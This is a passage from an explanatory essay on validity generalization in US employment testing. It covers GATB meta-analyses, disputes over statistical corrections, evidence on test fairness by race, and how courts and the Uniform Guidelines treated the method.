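According to *Employment Testing* (Madigan, Scott and colleagues, 1986), the Employment Service then applied the results of the 515 studies to all 12,000 jobs in the government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, because it regarded the jobs studied as representative. A local office could look up an employer's job, assign it to a family and rank applicants by a score designed for that family. This is a bolder inference than the one in the worked example, which applied a result from one workplace to the same type of job at another. The Service's inference assumes that the five families capture every difference between jobs that affects the tests' validity.

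The raw GATB figures also leave more room for real differences than the clerical example does. The cognitive correlations averaged .25 with a standard deviation of .15, and the studies averaged 75 workers. By the five steps, sampling error accounts for about 53% of the variation. Part of the remainder comes from differences between the job families and between training and job performance. The table compares these results with a later set of 160 studies of employment interviews that metafor uses as its example. The figures allow only for sampling error.

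| Set of studies | Average correlation | Variation due to sampling error | Leftover standard deviation | Value that 90% of settings exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 studies of a clerical test | .20 | 98% | .01 | .19 |
| Worked example | .20 | 81% | .06 | .13 |
| 515 studies of GATB cognitive scores | .25 | 53% | .10 | .12 |
| 160 studies of interviews | .20 | 25% | .13 | .03 |

The interviews have the same average correlation as the clerical test, but an employer could be much less confident that its own interview worked. The method can therefore provide evidence against generalizing as well as for it. DeGeest and Schmidt say the unexplained variation in interviews prompted some of the first research on whether standardized questions and scoring make interviews more accurate.

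Psychologists also tested situational specificity more directly. If features of the workplace cause the variation in results, repeating a study with the same test, job and workplace should give much the same result. Schmidt and Hunter checked this in 1984, as did Schmidt and other colleagues in 1985. Both times, results within one setting varied about as much as results from different settings usually do, and sampling error accounted for all of the variation. This is stronger evidence than the formula alone, because the two explanations make opposite predictions about repeated studies in one workplace.

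In three research projects reported in 1982, each team used the same tests and performance measures in several organizations and took care to avoid errors in the data. On average, chance and other statistical faults explained all the differences between organizations in how well the tests predicted performance.

Schmitt (1984) (not Schmidt) reviewed validity studies published between 1964 and 1982 and found that much of the variation in validity remained after allowing for sample size. The review covered many selection methods, including personality tests, which predicted performance less well than the others. The studies also rarely reported the figures needed for further corrections. The findings are a reason to doubt that validity never varies, but they do not support the older belief that one workplace's results are of little use to another.

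A generalized estimate can be far from what an employer would observe. The Virginia Tech study *A concurrent validation study of the United States Employment Service's validity generalization* covered 219 clerical workers at a bank and found a correlation of .16 between their GATB scores for one job family and their supervisors' overall ratings. The Employment Service's estimate of the true validity for that family was .53. If the average correlation were .28, the raw cognitive figure for that family, studies of this size would produce results from about .15 to .40, so sampling error could explain part of the gap. Most of the difference between .28 and .53 comes from the corrections, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the assumptions behind them.

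### Why most employers could not learn much from a local study

The sampling-error argument removed the main reason for requiring local validation studies, since the differences they were meant to detect were mostly due to chance. It also implied that a typical local study could not have detected such differences anyway.

Schmidt, Hunter and Vern Urry had made the second point in 1976. They showed that employers needed far larger samples than psychologists had assumed for a study to have adequate statistical power, which is its chance of finding a relationship that really exists. Supervisors' ratings are imprecise, and employers can usually study only people they have already selected, whose scores vary less than applicants' scores do. Both problems shrink the observed correlation. The three psychologists concluded that a sound local study was feasible much less often than their profession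 believed.

As the first table in this section shows, about six in ten studies with 68 workers and a correlation of .20 would fail to reach significance even though the test worked. DeGeest and Schmidt put average power at about 50% in many areas of research, so half of the studies would report a relationship and half would not, as happened with the 16 clerical studies. An employer that ran a typical local study of a working test had about an even chance of finding no significant relationship, and under the Uniform Guidelines that result could leave it unable to defend the test.

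Although larger companies employ most of the workforce, almost all US businesses have fewer than 100 workers, well short of the 190 or so that a study needs for a four-in-five chance of success. Validity generalization pooled workers as a cooperative study does, but it used existing research, so the employer did not have to recruit partners or wait for new results.

A large employer could still learn from its own study. With 500 workers in one job, it could estimate validity to within about .09 and might find that its workplace was unusual. The case for making every employer do this was much weaker, since a small study would mostly add noise to what researchers already knew.

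### Whether tests predict equally well for Black and white workers

Sampling error also produced misleading results about race. Some early studies seemed to support differential validity, the idea that a test's correlation with performance differs between groups. These studies often found a significant correlation for white workers but not for Black workers.

Small samples alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a test has a true validity of .20 for both groups, and a company studies 100 white workers and 40 Black workers. About 40% of such studies would find a significant correlation for white workers only, and about 11% would find one for Black workers only. A psychologist who counted significant results would conclude that the test worked better for white workers, even though the main difference was sample size.

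A test can correlate equally well with job performance in two groups and still treat them differently. National Academies Press' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* distinguishes unequal correlations from differential prediction, in which the same score corresponds to different expected performance in different groups. Suppose scores rise with performance in the same way for two groups, but at every score one group performs somewhat better on the job. The correlations could be identical, yet an employer that used one formula to predict everyone's performance would underestimate the better-performing group. Differential prediction matters more for hiring because it determines whether an employer that relies on the scores will misjudge one group's ability to do the work.

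By the early 1980s, most researchers had concluded that ability tests did not underestimate Black workers' performance. ATD's *Study Explodes Employment Test Myths* describes an early six-year study of three skilled occupations by the Civil Service Commission and the Educational Testing Service, a large test developer. The study found that carefully chosen written tests predicted performance fairly for white, Black and Mexican American workers. For the GATB, Madigan and colleagues cite an analysis of 51 studies in which the scores were more likely to overestimate Black workers' performance than to underestimate it. They describe the evidence that tests were fair in this sense as "overwhelmingly positive".

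McDaniel (2007), in *Validity generalization as a test validation approach*, writes that researchers rarely detect differential validity and argues that the Uniform Guidelines predate such findings. The claim about timing is only partly right, since serious doubts about differential validity were in print by 1973. The early conclusion that correlations were equal across groups was also less secure than the one about prediction. In 72 GATB studies that a National Research Council committee examined in 1989, the average correlation was .12 for Black workers and .19 for nonminority workers.

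Most of this evidence uses supervisors' ratings to measure job performance. If supervisors rated Black workers unfairly low, the test would appear to overestimate those workers' performance. This objection applies less to the Educational Testing Service study, to the extent that it used other measures, but almost all the GATB comparisons by race relied on ratings.

Accurate prediction also did not remove adverse impact. Madigan and colleagues consider a pass mark set at the majority group's average score, which about half of that group would pass. Only 23% of Black applicants would pass on cognitive ability, 25% on perceptual ability and 41% on psychomotor ability. The ratios of Black to majority pass rates are about .46, .50 and .82, so only psychomotor ability meets the four-fifths rule. An employer that used the cognitive score this way would have to justify it under the Uniform Guidelines,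 however well the score predicted performance for both groups.

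## How well the new method held up

Critics of the Uniform Guidelines often say the agencies should have adopted validity generalization as soon as the evidence was in. If they had done so in 1985, they would probably have relied on Hunter's estimate that cognitive tests predict job performance with a validity of .45. The studies behind that estimate had found an average correlation of only about .24. Two statistical corrections raised it to .45, and psychologists still disagree about one of them.

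### How a correlation of .20 becomes .40

The first correction allows for error in supervisors' ratings. Psychologists estimate the error from interrater reliability, the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same workers:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

If the reliability is .52, an observed correlation of .20 becomes .20 / .72, or .28. Lower reliability produces a larger correction, so an employer with careless ratings ends up with a higher corrected validity than one with careful ratings and the same raw result.

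The other correction is for range restriction, the narrower spread of scores among people already hired. If U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of hired workers' scores, and r is the correlation after the first correction, then:

corrected correlation = U × r / √[1 + (U² − 1) × r²]

If hired workers' scores spread .67 times as widely as applicants' scores, U is 1.49 and the .28 becomes .40. If they spread .90 times as widely, U is 1.11 and the .28 becomes only .31. This formula is for an employer that hired on the test alone. The versions for more complicated cases all need the same ratio, but most studies did not record applicants' scores. Researchers had to estimate the ratio, so the same data could give a validity of .31 or .40, depending on the estimate.

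### The 1989 review

The National Research Council's *Fairness in Employment Testing* (Hartigan and Wigdor, eds., 1989) was the first thorough check on Hunter's estimates. It reanalyzed the GATB, adding 264 studies from the 1970s and 1980s to the 515 that Hunter had used. The newer studies were larger, so each set covered about 38,500 workers.

Even before corrections, the average correlation with performance was lower in the newer studies, falling from .25 to about .20 for cognitive ability, from .25 to .17 for perceptual ability, and from .25 to .13 for psychomotor ability. The committee checked whether the newer studies covered different jobs, used different performance measures, included more Black workers, had more range restriction, or pooled workers from more employers. None explained much of the drop, and the committee concluded that it "remains a mystery". The military's test battery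 had shown no similar decline.

The committee then examined Hunter's corrections, which assumed a reliability of .60 for performance ratings. Most of the GATB studies that reported a reliability had asked the same supervisor to rate the same workers twice, about two weeks apart. That method gave an average of .86, but supervisors may have remembered their first ratings. Only four studies had compared different raters. The committee chose .80 as a cautious figure and admitted that the data were weak. Later estimates are closer to Hunter's figure. In 2022, Sackett and other psychologists estimated an average reliability of .46 for managers and .61 for non-managers. In *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), Zhou, Shen and colleagues estimated .68 for non-managers. They advise against using one average for all jobs.

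The committee had a better case on range restriction. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he pooled the workers from all his studies and treated them as the applicant pool for every job. But highly educated people seldom apply for minimum-wage jobs. Cognitive scores had a standard deviation of 53.0 across all the jobs combined, between 45.6 and 49.7 within each of the five job families, and 42.2 in the average study. The average study's standard deviation was therefore .80 of the figure for all jobs, but .85 to .93 of the figures for the job families. The committee agreed that some restriction must exist but, without data on real applicants, made no correction.

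For the newer studies, the committee's corrections gave cognitive ability a validity of .22. Hunter's comparable estimate, covering both job performance and training, was .47. Applying the committee's corrections to Hunter's studies gives about .28, so roughly three-quarters of the gap came from the corrections and the rest from the newer data. Using the most suitable GATB scores for each type of job, the committee estimated an average validity of about .30 across all 755 studies, with about 90% of jobs between .20 and .40.

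The committee nonetheless accepted the central claim of validity generalization, that results from some jobs apply to others that nobody has studied. But it thought the Employment Service would need to keep running studies, because validity differed between jobs and had fallen over time.

### The 2022 revision

For the next three decades, the most influential estimates were closer to Hunter's than to the committee's. In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter published a summary of 85 years of research that gave cognitive tests a validity of .51 in jobs of medium complexity. It had more than 6,500 citations by 2023. Le and Schmidt (2006) argued that even the earlier GATB estimates were seriously too low, because they came from a formula meant for employers that hire on the test alone.

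In 2022 Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens argued that the problem was the opposite. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that they objected to researchers applying the formulas to the wrong studies, not to the formulas themselves.

Researchers usually know applicants' scores only in predictive studies. Meta-analysts took the ratio from those studies and applied it to all the others. But about 80% of validity studies are concurrent, meaning they test current workers whom the employer hired by another method. These workers' scores vary less than applicants' scores only to the extent that that method favored the same people as the new test. The table shows how much less they vary, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

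| Correlation between the test and the employer's old way of hiring | Spread of workers' scores relative to applicants', if the employer hired the top half | If it hired the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| .30 | .97 | .96 |
| .50 | .92 | .89 |
| .70 | .83 | .77 |
| 1.00 (it hired on the test alone) | .60 | .41 |

Sackett and his coauthors found that the correlation between different kinds of hiring method is almost always below .50, so the spread in a concurrent study should usually be about .90 or more. A spread of .67 would require a correlation of about .81, even if the employer had hired only one applicant in ten. They therefore made no range correction where they had no sound basis for one. Their estimate for cognitive tests was .31. Hunter's job-performance studies give the same figure when their average of .24 is corrected only for the unreliability of ratings, using his own reliability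 estimate of .60.

The table compares the new estimates with those from 1998. The last column gives the gap between the average scores of white and Black people, in standard deviations.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Value that 90% of settings exceed | White–Black gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 | .18 | .23 |
| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 | .23 | .54 |
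| Scored questions about past experience | .35 | .38 | .26 | .33 |
| Work samples | .54 | .33 | .21 | .67 |
| Cognitive ability tests | .51 | .31 | .13 | .79 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 | −.01 | .32 |

Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers, moved to the top of the list. Cognitive tests, which had the largest racial gap, fell to the middle. The two are not quite comparable. *Revisiting predictor-criterion construct congruence* (2023) points out that cognitive ability is a trait, while an interview is a method that can measure several traits, including ability.

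The revision also shrank the estimated gain from adding a cognitive test to other hiring methods. Sackett and his coauthors combined six common methods and then removed the cognitive test. On the old estimates, the validity of the combination dropped from .66 to .46. On the new ones, it dropped from .61 to .56.

Many practitioners were relieved because their own studies had never matched the high published values. One reviewer of the 2022 paper asked, "Why didn't you publish this 40 years ago". In SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*, Sackett called the paper a "course correction" for the field.

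### The case for the higher estimates

Other psychologists rejected the revision. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, set out conditions under which range restriction matters in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues agree that such conditions exist but doubt that the average study meets them. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that many employers had probably hired on something close to cognitive ability, because employers have long regarded it as one of the best predictors. He also objects that the new estimate does not account for job complexity.

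Critics also point out that predictive and concurrent studies find similar raw correlations, though predictive studies should find lower ones if their range restriction were much worse. The 1989 committee had found no consistent difference in the GATB data, and in one of the two largest job families the predictive studies averaged .29 and the concurrent ones .24. This is good evidence against a sharp contrast between the two designs, but it doesn't show how much restriction they share. The committee also considered the labels too crude to be of much use, since nobody knew which employers had already used the GATB to hire.

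Defenders of the higher figure also note that Hunter knew how widely workers' scores spread, because the GATB records include a standard deviation for every sample. He lacked the spread among applicants. A study that Sackett himself co-wrote in 1994 found that the scores of applicants for a given job vary about 10% less than those of the whole workforce, and some critics would use that figure in the correction. Hunter's published results imply that workers' scores spread about .67 as widely as the workforce's. Allowing for the 10% raises this ratio to .74, which corrects the observed correlation of .20 from the earlier example to .36. The same adjustment raises the committee's ratio of .80 to .89 and gives a corrected correlation of .31, the value the 2022 revision would predict. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental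 Ability*, also trace overcorrection to the use of national norms in place of the spread among recent local applicants. This supports the committee's objection to Hunter's method, but not the decision to make no correction at all.

Sackett and his coauthors prefer to understate validity when the data are poor. Their critics reply that a deliberately low estimate is biased. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, calls any use of corrected validities for selection "a dubious practice".

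Newer data have lowered the estimate again. The studies behind the 1998 figure for cognitive ability were all at least 50 years old. A team that included Sackett collected 113 studies from this century and found an average raw correlation of .16. The journal version, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), gives a corrected validity of .22. The researchers suggested that the estimate fell because manufacturing jobs, which dominated the older studies, have become less common, and because employers now rate people partly on teamwork. Critics answer that work has become more complex, which should make ability matter more. They also suspect that the recent literature favors studies designed to promote newer kinds of test. The dispute is unresolved, but statistical corrections can't explain the fall in raw correlations from .25 to .20 to .16, since those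 figures are uncorrected.

The dispute continued into 2025, when *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) defended the use of these tests in hiring and admissions. Oh and two other leading critics of the revision were among the coauthors. In December 2025, SIOP's *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025) cited the 2022 paper to support the claim that well-designed selection can raise productivity by 20% to 50%. Such gains are proportional to validity, and the 2022 paper's main finding was that most validities are lower than psychologists had thought.

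### Whether the fairness findings held up

By the early 1980s most researchers believed that ability tests did not underestimate Black workers' performance. The 1989 committee reached a similar conclusion with more reservations. In its chapter on race (National Academies Press), the committee fitted a separate line relating test scores to ratings for each group in 72 studies. The slope of each line is the rise in expected performance with each extra test point, and the intercept sets the line's height.

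The slopes differed significantly in only two of the 72 studies, fewer than chance alone would be expected to produce. But each study had few workers, so it could easily miss a real difference. Across all 72, the committee found a steeper slope for nonminority workers in 47 and for Black workers in 25, a tendency too strong to put down to chance. The intercepts differed significantly in 26 studies, and in 25 of those the line for nonminority workers was higher. A single formula for everyone would therefore tend to predict slightly better ratings for Black workers than they received. Black workers with average scores typically received ratings about an eighth of a standard deviation below the prediction.

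The ratings may have been unfair. One review found that white supervisors rated the average white worker above 64% of Black workers, while Black supervisors rated the average Black worker above 67% of white workers. Another review found that racial gaps were about the same size on objective measures as on ratings, which suggests that supervisor bias did not fully explain the gaps in ratings.

Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of test bias research in preemployment testing*, reopened the question of whether employment tests are biased by examining the statistical method used to detect bias. They simulated nearly 16 billion samples, varying the amount of true bias, the number of workers, the share from minority groups, the reliability of the scores and the degree of range restriction. The results cast doubt on the accepted view that tests are unbiased or, at worst, favor minority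 applicants. In SHRM's *Avoiding Bias in Pre-Employment Testing*, Aguinis said that researchers had spent 40 years looking for bias "with a biased procedure".

Random error in test scores can, on its own, lead a researcher to conclude that a test favors the lower-scoring group. Suppose performance depends on ability in the same way in two groups, and each standard deviation of ability adds .30 standard deviations of performance. Suppose also that the groups' average ability differs by one standard deviation and the test has a reliability of .80. People in the lower-scoring group who reach a given score are more likely to have been lucky, so on average they will perform (1 − .80) × .30, or .06 standard deviations, worse than people in the other group with the same score. This effect could hide a small bias against the lower-scoring group, but it is too small to account for most of the gap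 between the lines in the GATB studies, which was typically about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The 2010 simulations show that the usual method can give wrong answers, not that employment tests are biased against Black applicants. In a later paper, announced in *Article in JAP challenging the "historical finding" of no test bias* (2023), Aguinis and Culpepper argue that psychologists should interpret racial differences in test results in light of slavery, legal segregation and exclusion from labor protections.

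### What a rule written in 1985 would have locked in

The claim that validity generalizes has held up, within limits. Both the 1989 committee and Sackett and his coauthors accept that an employer can learn a good deal about its own test from studies done elsewhere. Sackett and his coauthors still expect cognitive tests to have a validity above .13 in nine settings out of ten. That figure may be lower today, because an early version of the analysis of this century's studies implies only about .05. Validity does not generalize for every method, as the figure for unstructured interviews shows, and the stronger claim that it never varies between workplaces has not held up.

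Estimates of the validity have changed much more. If an employer hires the top fifth of applicants on a test, their scores average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants. At Hunter's validity of .45, their job performance would average .63 standard deviations above the mean. At .31 the gain is .43, and at .22 it is .31, about half the gain at .45. The adverse impact would be the same in each case, because it depends on the scores and not on how well they predict performance.

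A 1985 rule that adopted Hunter's figures would have written the larger gain into law. Under section 3B, employers should use an equally valid procedure if it has less adverse impact, but few alternatives would have qualified with the validity of cognitive tests fixed at .45 or more. On the 2022 estimates, a structured interview is more valid than a cognitive test and has less than a third of the racial gap.

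Such a rule might also have made its errors harder to find. Many of the 264 newer GATB studies were done because the Employment Service wanted more data on minority workers, and those studies revealed the drop in validity. If the agencies had told everyone in 1985 that existing research was enough, fewer people would have had a reason to collect new data.

The agencies could safely have dropped the demand that every employer run a local study. At a correlation of .16, the average in this century's studies, an employer needs about 300 workers for an adequate study, compared with about 190 at .20. Lower validity makes local studies harder to carry out, so the case against requiring them is stronger now than in 1985.

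## Whether the rules barred the new method

The Uniform Guidelines did not formally require every employer to run a local study, and they left some room for new techniques. Many personnel psychologists still came to see them as the main legal obstacle to validity generalization. In 2011, Michael McDaniel, Sven Kepes and George Banks published "The Uniform Guidelines are a detriment to the field of personnel selection" in *Industrial and Organizational Psychology*, a SIOP journal, and other specialists replied in the same issue.

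### The 2011 argument over the wording

McDaniel and his coauthors called the Uniform Guidelines "inaccurate and inconsistent with professional practice". They argued that the rules assume situational specificity, leave out meta-analysis, and treat validity as three separate types when psychologists now regard it as one concept. They granted that most of the evidence came after 1978, so they criticized the agencies that kept the rules more than the people who wrote them. Brink and Crenshaw replied that most of the criticisms were either wrong or trivial.

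The rules contain language that supports both sides on situational specificity. They tell an employer borrowing validity evidence to watch for other differences between workplaces, but borrowing would make no sense if every workplace were unique. In practice, the two sides disagree about how alike two jobs must be. Hunter's five broad job families are a much looser standard than section 7B, which requires the same major work behaviors at both places. A clerk who checks delivery notes and a clerk who copies account numbers might belong to the same family in Hunter's scheme, yet their employers could fail the section 7B comparison. Research gives good reason to think that such differences rarely decide whether a test of mental ability works at all, but less reason to think they never affect how well it works. How well it works matters to an employer defending a test with a large adverse impact.

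The charge about meta-analysis is stronger, although the Uniform Guidelines do not mention the method. Section 7B refers to "the available studies", so an employer could arguably rely on several at once. But each study generally has to show a statistically significant correlation, and if the true validity is .20, only about 38% of studies with 68 workers will do so. An employer that used only those studies would discard most of the evidence and overestimate the validity, because the significant studies would average about .32. A meta-analysis has to include the nonsignificant studies to get the right answer. Many older studies also lack the fairness evidence that section 7B requires. The employer's remaining option would be to offer a meta-analysis under the clause in section 14 that allows other professionally acceptable techniques.

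McDaniel and his coauthors were also right that the division into three strategies is out of date, since the profession has revised the 1974 *Standards* behind it. The division does most harm to employers with partial evidence of several kinds, such as a test that samples some of the work and also has a modest published correlation with performance. The rules offer no obvious way to combine the two. Some courts worked around this. In *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission*, a 1980 case about a police exam, the federal appeals court in New York treated the difference between content and construct validity as a matter of degree. It allowed the city to defend questions about fairly abstract abilities as samples of police work, although it rejected the exam for other reasons.

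Some complaints about the rules go too far, such as the claim that they ignore sample size. Section 14B leaves the employer to determine how many people a "meaningful" study needs, using all the relevant information, and lets it combine similar jobs to reach that number. The rules give no advice on how to calculate the number, but that is a smaller fault. Brink and Crenshaw's reply therefore holds for some of the complaints but not for the one about meta-analysis, because a method that depends on pooling studies is hard to use under a rule that judges them one at a time.

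Tonowski (2011), in *The Uniform Guidelines and Personnel Selection*, argued that revising the rules would not necessarily meet the critics' concerns and would create new complications. He thought both the problem and its solution lay with the psychological profession. Section 5A partly supports this view, because it had the agencies wait for the profession to accept a new strategy. If psychologists could not agree on what validity generalization had proved, the agencies had little to adopt. But agreement among psychologists could not by itself protect an employer, since enforcement staff put the Uniform Guidelines first.

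In the title of another reply, *Abolishing the Uniform Guidelines*, Outtz (2011) warned the critics to be careful what they wished for. Abolishing the rules would leave in place Title VII and the Supreme Court's decisions in Griggs and Albemarle. An employer whose test had adverse impact would still have to justify it, and judges would look to those decisions for the standard. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how judges had handled validity generalization. Outtz had testified against the tests in one of the earliest cases on the subject.

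### Validity generalization on trial

That case was *Pegues v. Miss. State Employment Service*, decided in 1980 by the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. Four Black job seekers sued the state employment office in Cleveland, Mississippi, on behalf of Black and female applicants. Among other complaints, they challenged three sets of tests drawn from the GATB, which the office used to refer people to table work, nurse aide jobs and training for practical nurses. The Department of Labor had developed the tests and was also a defendant. Hunter testified that validity did not change perceptibly with the location, the particular duties of the job or the people applying.

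Judge Orma Smith adopted this testimony as a finding of fact. He also accepted that even gross changes in job duties would not destroy a test's validity, so the plaintiffs could not win by showing that table work in Bolivar County differed from table work in the research. He went through the EEOC's guidelines provision by provision and found that the tests satisfied every one that applied.

Later courts had good reasons not to rely on the ruling. The plaintiffs had not shown adverse impact, so the defendants did not have to prove validity. The plaintiffs' chart of people who "failed" the tests included applicants with middling scores, whom the office could still refer to employers. The judge was also applying the EEOC's 1970 guidelines, which were in effect at the time of the alleged discrimination, rather than the 1978 rules. And the Labor Department had already run a study for each of the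 three sets of tests, so Hunter's evidence only had to show that those results applied in another county.

The harder case involved Atlas Paper Box, a manufacturer in Chattanooga, Tennessee, with a clerical staff of 25 to 30. In 1969 it began giving office applicants the Wonderlic, the test that Duke Power and Albemarle had used. It tried the test informally on managers, relatives and current clerks, and set a pass mark of 25. The publisher's manual recommended that score for secretaries, but only 21 for typists, 19 for file clerks and 18 for telephone operators. Among those tested, 148 of 699 white applicants and 3 of 52 Black applicants reached 25, so the Black pass rate was about .27 times the white pass rate. Between 1969 and 1984 the company hired 121 white office workers and no Black ones.

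Atlas had no validity study of its own and relied on two experts, Hunter and Mickey Petty. Petty had compiled studies of the Wonderlic in clerical jobs elsewhere. The average correlation was .25 in the concurrent studies and .15 in the predictive ones, and Hunter testified that the true values were much higher. The trial judge ruled for the company in *EEOC v. Atlas Paper Box Co* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, 1987). He thought any attempt to validate the test on so small a staff "would have been statistically meaningless". He was right about that, since a study of 30 clerks would have had about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true validity of .20.

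The Sixth Circuit reversed the trial judge in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Atlas Paper Box Company* (1989). Two of the three appeals judges objected that Hunter had never visited the office or studied what its clerks did. They held that the company had to show the similarity of the jobs "by such on site investigation" before it could use his theory. This required a local job analysis but not a local validation study, and section 7 would have led to roughly the same result. They left open whether Atlas could ever show that the Wonderlic was related to clerical work.

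Atlas was a poor test case for the idea. It hired 29 white applicants who had scored below the pass mark, four of them below 20, but did not hire seven Black applicants who had outscored those four. It also added points for some older white applicants but for no Black applicants. Even a test that predicts performance well cannot justify a pass mark that the employer waives for one race. The judges gave the hiring and scoring facts as their reasons for reversing, and added their view of validity generalization when they sent the case back.

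The source of the majority's rule matters more than the facts. On this point, the majority quoted Albemarle instead of citing the Uniform Guidelines. Under the quoted passage, a company may use a test in other jobs only if there are "no significant differences" between those jobs and the ones studied. The Supreme Court had taken that phrase from the EEOC's 1970 guidelines. The agencies replaced those guidelines in 1978, but eleven years later the majority still applied the old wording because it had become part of a Supreme Court opinion.

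The third judge, Julian Cook, wrote separately and did use the 1978 text. He thought the company's evidence was too weak to justify a new hearing. He wrote that Hunter's theory was "totally unacceptable under the relevant case law and professional standards". Later critics of validity generalization could quote this line, but Cook was not writing for the court.

Judge Cook's reasoning shows how section 5A worked in practice. The agencies had never published an evaluation of validity generalization, so he made one himself. He asked whether psychologists had accepted Hunter's approach and compared it with the 1985 edition of the professional *Standards*. That edition allowed an employer to rely on validity generalization when adequate local evidence was unavailable, provided its situation resembled those in the earlier studies. Judge Cook thought Hunter went further by treating intelligence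 tests as valid everywhere and proof of similarity as unnecessary. He recalled an earlier case about the Detroit fire department, in which Hunter had testified that cognitive ability was highly correlated with being a good lemon picker.

This part of the record supports Tonowski. Hunter's testimony went beyond the professional standard of the day, and a more careful expert could have met that standard. Petty had compared job descriptions at Atlas with the jobs in his studies and found them similar, and the EEOC's own expert largely agreed. But the descriptions came from asking employees what they did, and Judge Cook found them far below accepted norms. A proper job analysis of 25 or 30 clerks might have changed the outcome on this issue at modest cost. Atlas asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government opposed the request in the Justice Department's *Atlas Paper Box Company v.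 Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1989), and the justices declined.

Gulf Oil had done the kind of job analysis that Atlas had not. Black employees and applicants at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, challenged the aptitude tests it used to fill craft jobs, among other practices. For its validity study, Gulf had supervisors rate the importance of 117 duties and 37 abilities, and Judge Cook cited the case as an example of the detail that courts expected. Such an analysis lets a company show which jobs need the same abilities, so it can apply a study's results from one job to another. Gulf still spent years in court. According to *Bernard v. Gulf Oil Corporation*, a collection of the court opinions, the company won at trial in 1986, had to defend part of the judgment again after an appeal in 1988, and won a second time, a result the appeals court then upheld.

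In Melendez v. Illinois Bell, a federal court in Chicago ruled in 1994 that an aptitude test developed by AT&T was invalid and discriminated against Latino applicants. An appeals court affirmed in 1996. In *Junk Science, Test Validity, and the Uniform Guidelines for Personnel Selection Procedures*, a critique of the statistical dispute, Bryant and Siegel accuse the defense of exploiting loose wording in the rules. The Uniform Guidelines call a test unfair if one group scores lower and the gap does not appear in "a measure of job performance". An employer with many measures can look for one that shows a gap. If it had ten unrelated measures and the two groups really performed equally well, chance alone would produce a statistically significant difference on at least one about 40% of the time.

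Bryant and Siegel also object to pooling workers from different ethnic groups, which can produce a correlation where none exists within the groups. Suppose two equally large groups differ by one standard deviation in both their test scores and their ratings, and the test predicts nothing within either group. Combining the groups would produce a correlation of .20, the usual figure in studies of employment tests. For this reason, they argue that psychologists should re-examine validity generalization. Their warning is sound, but pooling cannot account for the general findings. The example assumes a much larger gap in ratings than most studies find, and a ratings gap of half a standard deviation would produce a correlation of only .11. In the GATB studies, scores also predicted ratings within the Black and nonminority groups separately, though not equally well.

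The four cases did not ban validity generalization. Judges were most receptive to it when the employer had studied the jobs, and least receptive when an expert asked them to assume that the jobs did not matter. Only Judge Cook rejected the theory as a matter of law, and he rejected an extreme version of it. But an employer choosing a test in 1990 would have found one favorable ruling that was unnecessary to the case's outcome and one clearly unfavorable appeals decision, so relying on validity generalization alone was a risky defense.

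### How guidance became binding in practice

Congress never gave the EEOC the power to issue binding rules about what counts as discrimination under Title VII. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court gave the 1970 guidelines "great deference" as an expert agency's view of the law. A year later, in *General Electric v. Gilbert*, the justices stressed that such guidelines do not have the force of a regulation. They applied a standard from a 1944 wage case, *Skidmore v. Swift*, under which a court gives an agency's view as much weight as its thoroughness, reasoning and consistency deserve.

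The EEOC and its partners suggested a firmer status when they announced in the Federal Register that they were adopting the 1978 guidelines "as final rules", and the guidelines have been in the Code of Federal Regulations ever since. The New York appeals court in the Guardians case held that courts should always consider the guidelines but should not treat them as conclusive. Judge Cook wrote that the guidelines did not bind his court, but that many courts had shown them "substantial deference" in such a technical area.

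In 1988 four justices wrote in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* that an employer did not need a formal validation study even to defend a standardized test. An EEOC memorandum on testing cases from 2000 to 2007 also stated that an employer must show that the test is job-related, but that a formal study is "not necessarily required".

Employers had good reason to follow the federal standards even when their lawyers knew the standards were not binding. In court, the other side's expert could go through the standards and point to every item an employer had missed. An employer that had followed them had a ready answer, while one that had used a newer method first had to explain to the judge why the standards were out of date.

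Each decision that relied on the guidelines also made them harder to change, because an agency cannot revise court opinions that quote the old version. The agencies had replaced the 1970 text before Atlas, but this did not change the rule that the majority applied.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves, overruling *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The direct effect on the Uniform Guidelines is small, because *Chevron* applied to agencies that can make binding rules, and the EEOC cannot make them under this part of Title VII. The *Skidmore* standard survives, so a judge may still find the Guidelines persuasive. The Court added that an agency's view deserves particular respect if it dates from about the time of the statute and has stayed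 the same since. The Guidelines meet only the second condition, because they stood unrevised for nearly fifty years but came fourteen years after the act. After *Loper Bright*, it is hard to argue that the phrase "great deference" obliges a judge to follow them.

The Court stated that its ruling did not reopen cases decided under the previous approach, and Albemarle remains the law. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress also required an employer to show that a practice with a disparate impact is "job related for the position in question". Because Congress wrote that requirement into the statute, no change in deference affects it. The requirement does not rule out evidence from other workplaces, but it gives a judge good reason to ask how that evidence relates to the job at issue. An employer relying on validity generalization after the withdrawal of the Guidelines began in 2026 would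 still face that question, as Outtz's warning implied.

### Text, enforcement and precedent

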